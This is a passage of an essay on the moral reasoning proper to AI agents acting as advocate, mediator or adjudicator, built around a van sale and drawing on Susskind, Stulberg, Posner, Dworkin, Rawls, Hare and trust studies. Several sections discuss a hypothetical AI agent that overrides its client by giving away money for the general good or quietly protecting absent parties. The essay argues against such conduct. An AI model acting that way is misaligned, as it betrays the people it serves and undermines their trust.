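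Need can even raise the Nash price. If the buyer would lose a job without the van, and would therefore pay up to $17,800, the halfway point moves to $15,050. Nash's rule favours the party who would lose less by walking away, who is seldom the person in greater need. Equalising the two parties' welfare gains wouldn't help the buyer either. With the buyer's original limit, and the buyer's dollars counting double, the gains are equal at about $14,633, because a small saving does the buyer as much good as a larger profit does the seller.

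A mediator who proposes $14,050 has therefore taken a position on whether need should count, just as much as one who proposes $12,300.

### When the neighbours pay

Now suppose the van has been sitting in a barn, and the buyer will park it on a narrow street and run the engine at five every morning. The noise and fumes cost 40 neighbours $100 each, or $4,000 in total. The buyer and seller gain $3,500 between them, so if everyone's dollars count equally, total welfare falls by $500. The buyer and seller would both still want the deal, and a mediator who asked only whether each was satisfied would call it a success.

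The price doesn't affect this result as long as everyone's dollars count equally. But if only the buyer's dollars count double, the total change in welfare is 15,300 − P, so the sale does more good than harm at any price below $15,300. Whether the sale is good for society can therefore depend on the weight given to the buyer's dollars, which nobody has measured.

There may also be a better deal that neither party would suggest. If a $600 repair to the exhaust would end the nuisance, it would turn a total loss of $500 into a gain of $2,900. The buyer and seller have no selfish reason to pay for the repair. The neighbours would contribute $15 each, but nobody has asked them.

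### An advocate's goal and its limits

An advocate that aimed at total welfare would give its client's money to someone else. A seller might approve, since people often give discounts to those who need them, but that is the seller's choice. The American Bar Association's rules let lawyers raise moral and social considerations when they advise a client. The seller's agent could likewise mention that the buyer seems short of money and ask whether the seller wants to take $500 off. If the seller says no, the agent should keep bargaining for a good price.

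An advocate that favored the needy would also be easy to exploit. Once buyers learned that the seller's agent lowered its price for people in difficulty, many would claim to be poor, and the agent would have few ways to check. Buyers who really were poor would gain little, because sellers would stop using the agent.

Concern for everyone's welfare can still limit what an advocate does. If the van's brakes are about to fail, the seller's agent should not help hide it, however much the seller would gain. The agent's goal is still to get the seller the best price, but from a buyer who knows about the brakes.

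The difficult part is deciding which harms are serious enough. A limit on serious harm applies to each person's loss separately, while a small welfare calculation adds the losses up. None of the 40 neighbours loses more than $100, so the limit would allow the sale even though total welfare falls. If the whole $4,000 fell on one neighbour with severe asthma, the same limit might forbid it. A strict utilitarian would find this arbitrary, since the total loss is the same either way.

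There are practical reasons to accept the difference. The seller's agent can recognise failing brakes but has little idea how 40 strangers feel about diesel fumes. The neighbours may also have other protection, such as rules on noise and emissions, whereas a buyer who doesn't know about the brakes has none. However, the neighbours never agreed to haggle, so an advocate can't excuse harming them the way it might excuse bluffing an experienced buyer.

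Small harms also add up when one company's agents arrange many sales. At a net loss of $500 each, 10,000 such sales would cost society $5 million without seriously hurting anyone. An agent handling one sale can do little about this. The marketplace could require an exhaust test before anyone lists a van, and a regulator could require it of every marketplace. Either could weigh the cost of the test against the benefit to neighbours, and the seller's agent would only have to obey the rule.

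### Should a mediator protect people who aren't there?

A mediator has no client whose money it would be giving away, so it seems better placed to think about the neighbours. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, the planning scholar Lawrence Susskind (1981) argued that mediators in environmental disputes have a duty to do so. He wanted them to worry about an agreement's effects on unrepresented people, joint gains the parties had missed, harm that spread elsewhere or appeared later, and the precedent the agreement set.

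Mediators had learned mostly from labour disputes, and Susskind thought those lessons didn't carry over to environmental ones. A union and an employer know who represents whom, and they will negotiate again in a few years. In a dispute over a dam, it may be unclear who counts as a party, and the losing side can't recover a flooded valley in later talks.

He examined three agreements that mediators had helped to reach. One switched a power station in Massachusetts from oil to coal, which risked worsening acid rain across the Northeast. Another, on a dam near Seattle, limited building in the river valley, which was likely to push development elsewhere. The third, mediated by Congressman Tim Wirth, concerned a water project near Denver. Local environmental groups joined those talks only after the main participants had settled the basic points, and ordinary water users never chose anyone to speak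 for them. The mediators did not seem very concerned about people outside the talks in any of the three cases.

Under Susskind's proposal, a mediator would try to get missing groups to the table and help weaker ones learn to negotiate. The mediator should probably refuse a dispute where one side is far too powerful, and withdraw if the parties seek an agreement that is unjust to someone absent. Susskind admitted that these duties would make it harder for a mediator to appear neutral and keep the parties' trust. To enforce them, he preferred attaching mediators to courts or government agencies over licensing them. He also wanted public money for groups that couldn't afford a representative.

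Joseph Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that someone with these duties would no longer be a mediator. He argued in part that parties tell a neutral which terms they could live with because the neutral has no stake in the outcome. They would hesitate to tell Wirth, who had publicly backed one side's position before he began and had the political power to hurt those who resisted. Similarly, if the van's buyer knows that the mediator is looking out for the neighbours, the buyer might not mention where the van will be parked. The mediator then couldn't protect the neighbours, and might not learn about the buyer's deadline either.

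Stulberg also doubted that mediators could know enough. A mediator doesn't know who all the absent people are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. To guarantee that no better agreement existed, the mediator would have to consider every technical solution and predict its effects on jobs, taxes, schools and much else. He thought this might be impossible even in principle, partly because it involves comparing one person's gains with another's.

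Stulberg's deeper objection was that nobody has given mediators the right to insist on the best outcome, even if they could identify it. He compared the idea to letting "philosopher-kings" take part in citizens' affairs. If mediation protects the public badly, he argued, society should use another procedure, such as a court case or a referendum. In his view, asking the mediator to protect the public was like resolving deadlock by letting the mediator impose a decision, which would turn mediation into arbitration.

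Stulberg still expected mediators to ask the parties how outsiders who could block an agreement would react. This is sensible if the aim is a lasting deal, but it protects outsiders according to their power to block the deal. A mediator who followed this advice would ask about a neighbour with a lawyer but overlook one who works nights and has never heard of a nuisance claim.

Stulberg also discussed an employer and a union that agree to discriminate by race in hiring. He thought the mediator should ask the parties whether the policy is legal, whether they would accept everyone acting on the same principle, whether their own members and the authorities would allow it, and whether it serves their interests. If they still want the policy, the mediator can withdraw. Stulberg described withdrawing as a decision the mediator makes as a moral agent and not as a mediator, and compared it to the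 decision of a soldier ordered to commit an atrocity.

His argument about knowledge succeeds against a mediator who promises the best outcome for everyone, but it is much weaker against one who asks a question. A mediator needs no theory of welfare to ask "Will the engine bother anyone in the mornings?", and the answer might lead to a $600 repair. The argument about trust is partly empirical, and neither article tested it. How much the parties hold back probably depends on what the mediator would do with their answers.

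The two men resumed their argument at a 2011 panel, transcribed in *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012). The duty Susskind described now sounded milder. If the talks were clearly going to hurt an absent group, he would ask the parties whether that group should have a seat. Stulberg asked the audience to imagine mediating between General Motors and its union, with the company demanding lower pay for some workers and threatening to move jobs to Brazil. Many people outside the room would suffer either way, but he thought it was not the mediator's job to represent them, because the law already gave the parties a way to choose their representatives. That reply works less well for the van sale, where no law gives the neighbours a representative.

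The third panellist, Bernard Mayer, thought both men were asking the wrong question. Mediators affect outcomes whatever they believe about neutrality, but they lack the power to guarantee good ones. He argued that most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designs the process and decides who takes part.

Susskind has also strongly defended neutrality. In a passage reproduced on the Kluwer Mediation Blog (2018), he calls it central to the value that dispute-resolution professionals add, because it earns trust. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just How Important Is Neutrality in Mediation?*, he also urged neutrals to stay out of political activism. These views can be compatible with his 1981 position, since someone can be neutral between the people at the table and still care who is missing from it. In *Building Consensus*, an essay looking back on more than 20 years of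 environmental mediation, Susskind listed as an open question whether fairness requires proxies for interests that are hard to represent, such as those of future generations.

Stulberg (2012) still insisted on neutrality, writing that without it citizens would have good reason to criticise courts and agencies that push people into mediation. His concern is serious for AI mediators on marketplaces, because a buyer may have no other way to complain. If the marketplace's mediator quietly protected the neighbours, or the marketplace's own reputation, the buyer would be bargaining against a mediator presented as neutral.

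Disclosure would solve much of this. The marketplace could announce that its mediator asks every pair about effects on other people and that the pair may ignore the question. Stulberg accepted that an intervener may pursue the public interest if the parties know about it and agree, though he thought such a person should not be called a mediator. The AI mediators in the experiments so far looked for ways to benefit the people in the conversation, so we can't tell from these experiments how parties would react to a question about anyone else.

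### Should a judge maximise wealth?

The buyer complains about the mileage after the sale, so the adjudicator has to decide who bears a $2,000 loss. In 1979 the American law professor Richard Posner, later a federal judge, proposed that judges should maximise society's wealth. Wealth here means the dollar value of everything people have, measured by what they would pay for it or, if they already own it, what they would demand to give it up.

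A refund on its own doesn't change total wealth, because the seller loses what the buyer gains. Posner's approach becomes useful when the judge asks how the ruling will affect later sales. Suppose a seller can check the odometer against the service records for $20, while a buyer would have to pay a mechanic $150 to learn the same thing. If wrong readings are common and costly enough to be worth preventing, making sellers liable saves $130 a sale, because it gives the seller, who can check for less, a reason to do it. The buyer therefore gets the refund, and would get it even if they weren't poor.

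A judge who maximised welfare one case at a time would reach different results. If the buyer's dollars count double, moving $2,000 from seller to buyer raises welfare by 2,000 units, so the judge would order the payment even if the buyer had invented the complaint about the mileage.

Most economists who want the law to promote welfare reject this way of judging. In a 2002 book, the Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that society should choose legal rules based only on how they affect people's wellbeing, with no separate weight for fairness. They counted any satisfaction people take in fair treatment as part of wellbeing, and they cared about how wellbeing is distributed. But they thought taxes and benefits generally redistribute income better than legal rules do. If poor buyers won refunds more easily, sellers would charge them more or refuse to deal with them.

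Their main argument against fairness is that anyone who gives it independent weight must sometimes prefer a rule that makes everybody worse off. For example, a group of dealers might buy and sell vans among themselves equally often. Fairness might seem to require a refund for every innocent mistake about mileage. Over time each dealer would pay as much in refunds as they received, but every claim would cost $500 to settle. Unless the refunds made readings more accurate, every dealer would be better off without them.

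This argument is good when it applies to dealers who sometimes buy and sometimes sell. It is weaker in the mileage dispute, where the seller runs a garage and the buyer may buy one van in ten years. Dropping the refund rule there would benefit sellers at the expense of buyers. Kaplow and Shavell would reply that welfare includes both groups. But a buyer who loses $2,000 so that sellers can save more than that gets nothing in return.

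The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked Posner's theory in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). He imagined that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensation and gives it to Amartya. Society's wealth rises by a dollar, because the book now belongs to someone who would pay more for it. Dworkin denied that this made society better in any respect. In a second version, Derek is poor and ill and would sell the book, one of his few comforts, only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and hardly cares about it. Wealth still rises, even though the transfer is now cruel.

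The same reasoning would let a tribunal take the van from a seller who values it at $12,000 and give it to a buyer who values it at $15,000, without making the buyer pay. Posner answered that wealth maximisation tends to respect rights and that people would generally agree in advance to rules that make society richer. Dworkin and other critics objected that people who would have agreed have not actually agreed. Posner later settled for a more modest, practical defence of efficiency in judge-made law.

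Another of Dworkin's objections applies even if one replaces wealth with welfare. In the 1970s, he distinguished arguments of principle, about what someone has a right to, from arguments of policy, about what would benefit the community. He thought legislatures may act on either, but judges should decide cases on principle. Voters haven't elected most judges to set policy. And if a judge invents a new duty to make future sales run better, the seller pays for breaking a rule that didn't exist on the day of the sale.

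The line is less clear than Dworkin needed it to be, because many legal rights depend on consequences. A seller might have a duty to take reasonable care over the mileage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand treated it as unreasonable to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Dworkin replied that a judge can weigh such costs to work out what two people owe each other, without aiming at the good of the community. So the adjudicator in the mileage dispute may consider that a check would have cost the seller $20, but should not order a refund because the buyer needs the money or because it would deter other garages.

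Economists and Dworkin agree more about the judge's job than about the purpose of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* explains that policy analysts evaluate a rule by whether it leads people to act in ways that increase welfare. But they also assume that judges will enforce the rule whatever the judges think of it, as GPT-5 did with an unpopular cap on damages. They have to assume this because a rule can't affect sellers' behavior if sellers expect judges to ignore it.

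### Welfare as a reason for the role

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls turned this division of labour into a general defence of utilitarianism. He distinguished the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. If a boy asks why J went to jail, his father answers that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people jail each other at all, his father answers that it protects everyone. The judge looks back at what J did, while the legislator considers what would benefit society in the future. Rawls added that different kinds of argument suit different offices.

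Rawls's main example was the old complaint that utilitarians would hang an innocent man to stop a crime wave. He asked who would have the authority to do this, and imagined an institution, "telishment", whose officials could secretly frame someone whenever they thought it would help society. People could not check these officials, and would not know whether a convicted man was guilty or whether they themselves might be next. A utilitarian would have little reason to set up such an institution, even if one hanging, taken alone, might do some good.

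A utilitarian advocate has much the same defect. If the van sells for $12,300, the seller can't tell whether the agent got the best price available or gave $1,750 to a stranger for the sake of society. Sellers would wonder this about every sale, even when the agent had bargained as hard as it could.

Rawls also explained that people miss the distinction because they take what he called the summary view of rules. On that view, a rule is only a summary of what has usually turned out best, and anyone may set it aside when a case looks different. On the practice view, rules define the activity, so nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes (2009), a batter who asks for a fourth strike probably hasn't understood the game. A player can argue for changing the rules, but not for getting four strikes in one turn at bat because the crowd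 would enjoy it.

Stulberg's reply to Susskind has the same structure. He objected that Wirth had been doing something other than mediating, not that he had mediated badly, and even thought Wirth's intervention had worked. This objection settles what to call Wirth's job but not whether society needs more people to do it. As Mayer said, that is a question about the design of the practice.

The English philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar position by studying how people think, and in a 1981 book he described two levels of moral thinking. In daily life people should follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and being loyal to clients, because they are short of time and information and are good at making excuses for themselves. When they have time to reflect, or when two principles conflict, they should think as utilitarians and ask which principles would do the most good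 if people absorbed them. For Hare, a good lawyer feels uncomfortable about betraying a client even when a quick calculation seems to favour it.

Critics of such theories ask why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. In 1956 the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called following it anyway "rule worship". Hare could reply that people who believe they have found such a case are usually mistaken. Rawls could reply that an advocate who gives away a client's money is no longer acting as an advocate. But his practice view explains only what counts as acting in a role, not when a person should step out of it, as a batter can leave a game to save a drowning child.

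### When the role does plain harm

Spaulding v. Zimmerman, a Minnesota case, is a harder test of the theory than the van example. In 1957 the lawyers defending a claim over a car crash learned from their own doctor that the injured claimant, David Spaulding, had a dangerous bulge in his aorta, probably caused by the crash. Neither he nor his lawyer knew, and the defence lawyers settled the claim for $6,500 without telling them. Another doctor found the bulge about two years later, in time to operate. In 1962 the state's Supreme Court allowed Spaulding to reopen the settlement because he had been a minor when a court approved it, but didn't find that the defence lawyers had been obliged to tell him about the bulge.

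Keeping silent risked a young man's life to save some money. A defender of the two-level view could say that the secrecy rule needed changing. The profession did later add today's exception for preventing a death, though too late to help Spaulding in 1957.

Rawls allowed for such cases. He thought practices usually accept the defence that following the rule would have had extremely severe consequences, even if nobody has written that exception down. He distinguished this from a general permission to weigh each case on its merits. Spaulding's case easily fits the exception. The choice was between his life and a sum of money, the danger was specific and known, and nobody else could warn him. The neighbours' $100 each falls far outside the exception, even though the sale of the van does slightly more harm than good.

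Mediators and adjudicators seldom need such a drastic exception. A mediator can withdraw, as Stulberg suggested, though the parties may then sign the discriminatory agreement without help. An adjudicator often has some discretion within the rules. If a judge finds that the seller owes $2,000 but would lose their home by paying it all at once, the judge may be able to order instalments, which protects the seller while still upholding the debt.

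Stulberg's mediator steps out of the role and acts as a person with a conscience and a reputation. With an AI, someone has to decide most of this beforehand. A developer can train a model to refuse in extreme cases, but the parties didn't choose the developer and usually can't question it. They should at least be able to read in advance what would make the system stop and whom it would tell.

### If an AI can calculate better than people can

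Rawls wrote that, on the summary view, a society of perfectly rational utilitarians would have no rules, because everyone could work out the best act each time. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias, who would never need simple principles. If people need roles only because they calculate badly, an AI that calculates well should be able to do without them.

The van example shows one flaw in this argument. If the buyer's dollars count double, a loyal agent's sale at $14,050 produces 5,250 units of welfare, and a utilitarian agent's sale at $12,300 produces 7,000. The utilitarian agent therefore seems to do a third more good per sale. But 5,250 is three quarters of 7,000, so if more than a quarter of sellers stopped selling through the utilitarian agent, it would do less good in total than the loyal one. Sellers who gain nothing have good reason to stop.

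A cleverer utilitarian agent would foresee this and leave sellers enough profit to keep them coming back. It would also need sellers to trust it with their lowest price, so it would have to promise not to use that price against them, and keep the promise even when breaking it looked worthwhile. Its own calculations would therefore lead it to behave very much like a loyal advocate.

The agent also lacks some information that it can't calculate, such as how much good a dollar does the buyer, and the buyer gains by exaggerating that amount. An AI with access to the buyer's bank account could make a better estimate, but many buyers would rather pay more for the van than share their bank statements.

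Scale is another reason to keep the roles. A human lawyer's exception for a needy opponent may remain an exception, but if a developer trains a model to make it, every copy will do so in every similar negotiation, and buyers will soon find out. The developer is in the position of Rawls's legislator and has to ask what would happen if everyone knew about the policy. Even a utilitarian who wants to judge each act separately has to think about rules here, because the single act of training a model affects thousands of negotiations.

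Even if an AI could tell that $12,300 was the best price for society, it would still need authority to act on that judgement. Stulberg's question about who authorised the mediator and Dworkin's objection to making one person bear a loss for others' benefit would both still apply. The seller can give that authority by telling the agent to go easy on a buyer in trouble, or both parties can agree to let an AI set whatever price does the most good. Without such consent, even an AI that calculates perfectly has no more authority than the tyrant who took Derek's book.

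Better calculation weakens rules that exist only because people are slow or ignorant. Part of Stulberg's case against Susskind was that a mediator can't know what absent people want. An AI mediator could write to all 40 neighbours, collect their answers within a day, and work out that $15 from each would pay for a quieter exhaust. It would need the buyer's permission first, since the buyer may not want the neighbours to know about the van.

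## Do people want different moral reasoning from each role?

A van seller might want an agent who puts the seller first and a mayor who cares about everyone in town equally. Psychologists have tested whether people's trust in a utilitarian depends on that person's role, though mostly for the roles of friend, spouse and politician rather than advocate, mediator and adjudicator.

Their studies usually split utilitarianism into two parts, following *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018). Impartial beneficence means counting everyone's wellbeing equally, including a stranger's and a relative's. Instrumental harm means hurting someone to help a greater number. An agent that cuts the van's price because the buyer is poor shows impartial beneficence. A tribunal that makes an innocent seller pay, so that other sellers will check their odometers, commits instrumental harm.

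### Friends, spouses and presidents

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber et al., 2018) reports four online studies with 2,086 people. In one story, a grandmother wins $2,000 and can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In another, a woman can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding flooded homes. Some participants read that the woman helped her relative, and others that she helped the strangers. They rated her from 1 to 7 as a possible friend, spouse, boss and president of the United States. In the later studies, participants rated someone who had given an opinion on the story, and some read about instrumental harm (harming some people to help others) instead.

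The table shows the gap in average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, known as Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one. A positive number means people preferred the person who favoured family, and a negative number means they preferred the one who favoured strangers.

| Rated as | Study 1 (192 people) | Study 2 (461) | Study 3 (235) | Study 4 (227) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
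| Friend | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Spouse | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Boss | 0.00* | 0.04* | 0.28 | 0.13* |
| President | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.00* | −0.16* |

*Not statistically significant.

The preference for an impartial president was significant only in the first two studies, so it is less reliable than the difference between the roles. In all four studies, favouring strangers counted against someone as a friend but not as a president. Weighted by sample size, the person who favoured family leads by 0.56 as a friend and trails by 0.21 as a president.

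Participants rarely thought that helping strangers made someone a worse person. In the first study, they rated the woman's morality at 5.93 when she helped strangers and 5.91 when she helped her family. But they rated her loyalty at 4.64 when she helped strangers and 6.55 when she helped her family. They seem to have admired her about equally in both cases, but doubted that she would put a friend first if she had helped strangers.

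The doubt disappeared when participants played for money. In one game, they had 30 cents and could send some to a partner. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Participants sent an average of 18.6 cents to a partner who favoured strangers and 18.5 cents to one who favoured family. This makes sense, because the participants were strangers to their partner. The van's buyer is also a stranger to the seller's agent, and would presumably be glad if it cared about strangers.

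People judged support for instrumental harm much more harshly. In one story, the choice was whether to inject lab assistants with test substances, killing some of them, to find a vaccine that would save many more people. Participants viewed supporters of the injections less favorably as potential friends in all three studies that measured this (d = 0.77 to 1.35), and less favorably as presidents in two of the three.

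These averages partly depend on who took part. Between 63% and 85% of participants in each study thought the woman should help her relative. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) found that participants' own moral views strongly affected whom they trusted, and that utilitarians tended to trust other utilitarians. A company's customers might therefore want something different from an agent if most of them were utilitarians.

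### Leaders in a pandemic

The 2018 stories involved choosing between family and strangers, which presidents don't usually have to do in office. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) used dilemmas about COVID-19 and recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries. Of these, 17,591 rated their trust in leaders who took utilitarian or non-utilitarian positions. As a behavioural measure, 12,638 voted for a leader to pass on a charitable donation, knowing the leader could keep some of the money.

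On both measures, leaders lost trust when they endorsed instrumental harm and gained it when they endorsed impartial beneficence. According to Michigan State University's summary, people trusted national leaders who tried to save the most lives worldwide more than those who favoured their own citizens.

This result went against a guess by Everett, Faber and colleagues in the 2018 paper that people might want leaders to be impartial among their own citizens but not between countries. The later study is much larger and more international, so it is better evidence about leaders. But it did not cover friends, so it can't confirm the contrast between roles by itself. A pandemic is also an unusual case, because treating people abroad can protect people at home.

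### What people expect from an AI's morals

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) report four studies of moral advice from humans and AI, with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, even when the advice was identical. They trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, especially when the advice involved direct harm. They also expected an AI to be more utilitarian than a human. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human adviser.

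If that expectation extends to negotiation, the van's seller may wrongly suspect an AI agent of giving money away for the general good. A developer who wants sellers to use a loyal agent may have to say that it is loyal and offer some proof.

Other studies have conflicting results on whether people hold AI to the same moral standard as humans. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) cites three in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a person. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) found that people judged a utilitarian decision more moral when a human made it. The scenarios and robots differed, and making a decision is not the same as giving advice, so neither result shows what people would think of an AI that negotiates or judges.

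People can also distrust AI advisers in general and still like their advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found both sets of answers about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's when they had to choose.

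In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others treated the robot's advice as one input among several, and nobody described following it blindly. People can weigh an adviser's recommendation this way, but the loser of a binding arbitration must comply with the award.

### How fair an AI judge seems

Most research on AI judges has been about fairness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which ordinary people saw proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the party a hearing and when people could understand its decision. In some circumstances, people thought the AI court was no less fair than a human one.

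The gap seemed to come mainly from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the party could speak, or whether the judge understood their point of view, mattered less. This counts against the idea that most people object to AI judges because they want a human to listen.

In 2023 Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach compared different mixtures of human and machine decision-making in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated machine predictions with heavy human involvement as the fairest and purely automatic decisions as the least fair. In the American Arbitration Association's system, a human arbitrator reviews an AI's draft, so it should appeal to the public if people believe that the human really reviews it.

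Surveys of arbitration professionals need more care, because some of the organisations that run them sell AI. In September, the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) announced a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi. The survey found that professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, although concerns remain. The association has an AI arbitrator to promote, and Jus Mundi sells a research tool, which one of its executives promoted in *Twenty Leading Arbitration Experts Put Jus AI to the Test* (Vagenheim, 2025). Both organisations would benefit if lawyers believed that people come to trust AI by using it.

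The finding may well be true, but comparing users with non-users can't establish the cause the headline suggests, because lawyers who already trust AI are more likely to use it. A lawyer who trusts a tool to find case law may also still not want it to decide a dispute.

A survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case (2025) drew 2,402 responses and 117 interviews. According to The Asia Business Daily's *91% of Arbitration Practitioners Plan to Use AI*, 64% had used AI for research and 91% expected to. But one respondent said the arbitrator should know the case better than anyone, and that AI couldn't do this. An arbitration lawyer told the newspaper that most practitioners oppose using AI in awards.

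Arbitrators seem cautious. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a survey in which only 13% of respondents used AI tools and 25% expressed some openness to them. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported in March 2026 that many lawyers were excited about the new system but reluctant to be the first to try it.

Someone could think an AI judge perfectly fair and still disagree with others about whether it should enforce a seven-day deadline against a buyer who was in hospital. A developer can't learn from Chen and colleagues' experiments or these surveys which kind of judge people would prefer.

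### Is an AI advocate a friend, and an AI adjudicator an official?

Together, these results might suggest that people will judge an AI advocate like a friend and want loyalty from it, but judge an AI adjudicator like a public official and want it to show equal concern for everyone.

The comparison with a friend is fairly good, since people want both friends and advocates to put them first. The objection to an impartial advocate might even be stronger, because the seller's agent would be giving away the seller's money, while the grandmother gave away her own winnings. But people don't choose friends to win arguments for them, and a seller might accept ruthlessness in an agent that they would dislike in a friend. The buyer would probably prefer the seller's agent to care about strangers.

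The comparison between an adjudicator and a president is much weaker, because "impartial" means different things in the two jobs. An impartial president in these studies gives equal weight to everyone's wellbeing, while an impartial judge applies the same law to both parties. A judge who gave a refund to a poor buyer with no valid claim might be impartial in the first sense but would be biased in the second. Evidence that people trust impartial leaders is therefore not evidence that they want utilitarian judges. The dislike of instrumental harm probably carries over better, since few people would want to appear before a judge who might punish them as a warning to others.

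None of the people in these studies resembles a mediator. The buyer and seller presumably each want a mediator who doesn't favour the other side, but it is unclear whether they would also want the mediator to think about the neighbours.

### An experiment that would test it

None of these studies varied both an AI's role and its moral reasoning. Myers and Everett varied the reasoning of AI advisers, and Chen and colleagues compared human and AI judges. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study that varied a chatbot's tone and the seriousness of the situation. In Project Deal, employees rated how fair their AI agents' deals were, but all the agents had the same role.

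In a suitable experiment, an advocate, a mediator and an adjudicator could each shift the same $500 from the van's seller to a poorer buyer. The seller's advocate would accept $500 less than it could get, the mediator would propose a price $500 lower than it otherwise would, and the adjudicator would award the buyer $500 more than the law supports. Each would explain that the buyer needed the money more. In the comparison versions, each would stick to its usual duties. Half of the participants would read about an AI and half about a human.

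The experiment would have 12 versions. It would need roughly 200 people per version, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 between two roles for the AI alone. That difference is about half the gap between friends and presidents in the 2018 studies. A follow-up could add instrumental harm, which had the opposite effect from impartial beneficence on trust in leaders.

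Participants should choose between the agents both before and after they learn whether they are the buyer or the seller. This would separate people who think an agent's job is to be loyal from those who want a loyal agent only once they know they are the seller, out of self-interest. All the agents should use the same tone, because people in the study that PsyPost describes tended to trust a warm chatbot more when the stakes were low but rated a competent one more highly when they were high.

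The choices should also have consequences within the experiment, since the 2018 ratings and money games produced different results. One model is *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), which compared human and automated punishers in a game about contributing to a common fund instead of only asking people about imaginary courts.

### Trusted or trustworthy?

Such an experiment would measure what people trust, and people can be wrong about what deserves trust. In the third of the 2018 studies, participants played a game in which each player did better by cheating, but both did better if neither cheated than if both did. Participants who rejected utilitarian choices cooperated with 73% of the partners who agreed with them but only 55% of the utilitarian ones. Utilitarian participants, however, cooperated at least as often as everyone else (77% of the time, compared with 64%). Their partners'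 suspicion was unjustified in that game, although a single round with a stranger is a poor test of loyalty to a friend or client.

People can also think a process is fairer than it is. If a hearing makes an AI court seem fairer, a company could add a text box where the van's buyer tells their story, and then have the AI ignore it. Fairness ratings would probably rise, but the buyer's chances of winning would stay the same. Doubts about accuracy are easier to address honestly, because a tribunal can test its system on cases with known answers and publish the results.

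In *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, the American Arbitration Association argues that people trust human decision-makers every day without seeing how they reach their conclusions, so it is odd to demand more of AI. This complaint about a double standard is reasonable, but it could equally justify checking human arbitrators more closely. Even a system that lets outsiders inspect its reasoning can reach the wrong result.

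How much people's wishes should count also depends on the role. Sellers are free to keep or give away their own money, so if they prefer a loyal agent, that nearly settles how hard the agent should bargain. An adjudicator's decision, however, takes money from someone who may object. Even if most people wanted judges to favor the party with the more sympathetic story, the other party would still be entitled to a decision based on the evidence. Public opinion matters more to whether a town should have an AI tribunal at all, because a tribunal can't settle many disputes if people don't accept it.

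## May one system switch between partisan and neutral work?

If an AI agent sells a van for its owner and the buyer later disputes the mileage, a marketplace might find it convenient to have the same agent settle the dispute, because it already has the messages, the service records and the buyer's complaint. A human lawyer who had acted for the seller would ordinarily have to turn that job down, but the reasons apply only partly to software. One reason is that a lawyer can't forget a client's secrets, a problem that a new copy of the model would avoid by starting without them. However, one popular model could argue both sides of thousands of disputes a day and also judge the results, which no lawyer does.

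### Rules for people who change roles

Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if the interests of two current clients directly oppose each other, or if duties to someone else create a significant risk of limiting the lawyer's work for a client. The lawyer may still represent both clients if they reasonably believe they can do so well, the law permits it, and both clients give informed consent, confirmed in writing. But consent never allows a lawyer to press one client's claim against another in the same lawsuit. A comment on the rule also forbids acting for both sides of a negotiation when their interests are fundamentally antagonistic.

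Once the van's buyer and seller have agreed on a price, one lawyer could probably draw up the papers for both, but could hardly negotiate that price for both, because advising the seller to hold out for $14,000 would hurt the buyer.

Rule 1.12 covers the move from neutral to advocate. A lawyer who personally took a substantial part in a case as a judge, arbitrator or mediator may not later represent anyone in it without written consent from all the parties. The lawyer's colleagues may take the case if the firm keeps the former neutral away from it (known as a screen), gives that lawyer no share of the fee and promptly notifies the parties. Under the mediators' standards, a mediator who wants to become an arbitrator in the same dispute must explain what will change and get the parties' consent.

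Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, sometimes tried to serve everyone in a dispute. In 1907 James Lennox, whose family leather business was failing, came to him for advice. Brandeis recommended handing the business's assets to a trustee for its creditors, and one of Brandeis's law partners became the trustee. Lennox had believed that Brandeis was his lawyer. When Lennox's next lawyer asked whom Brandeis had represented, Brandeis replied that he had been counsel for the situation, a phrase now usually quoted as "lawyer for the situation". Opponents raised the episode in 1916, when the Senate was considering his nomination to the Supreme Court.

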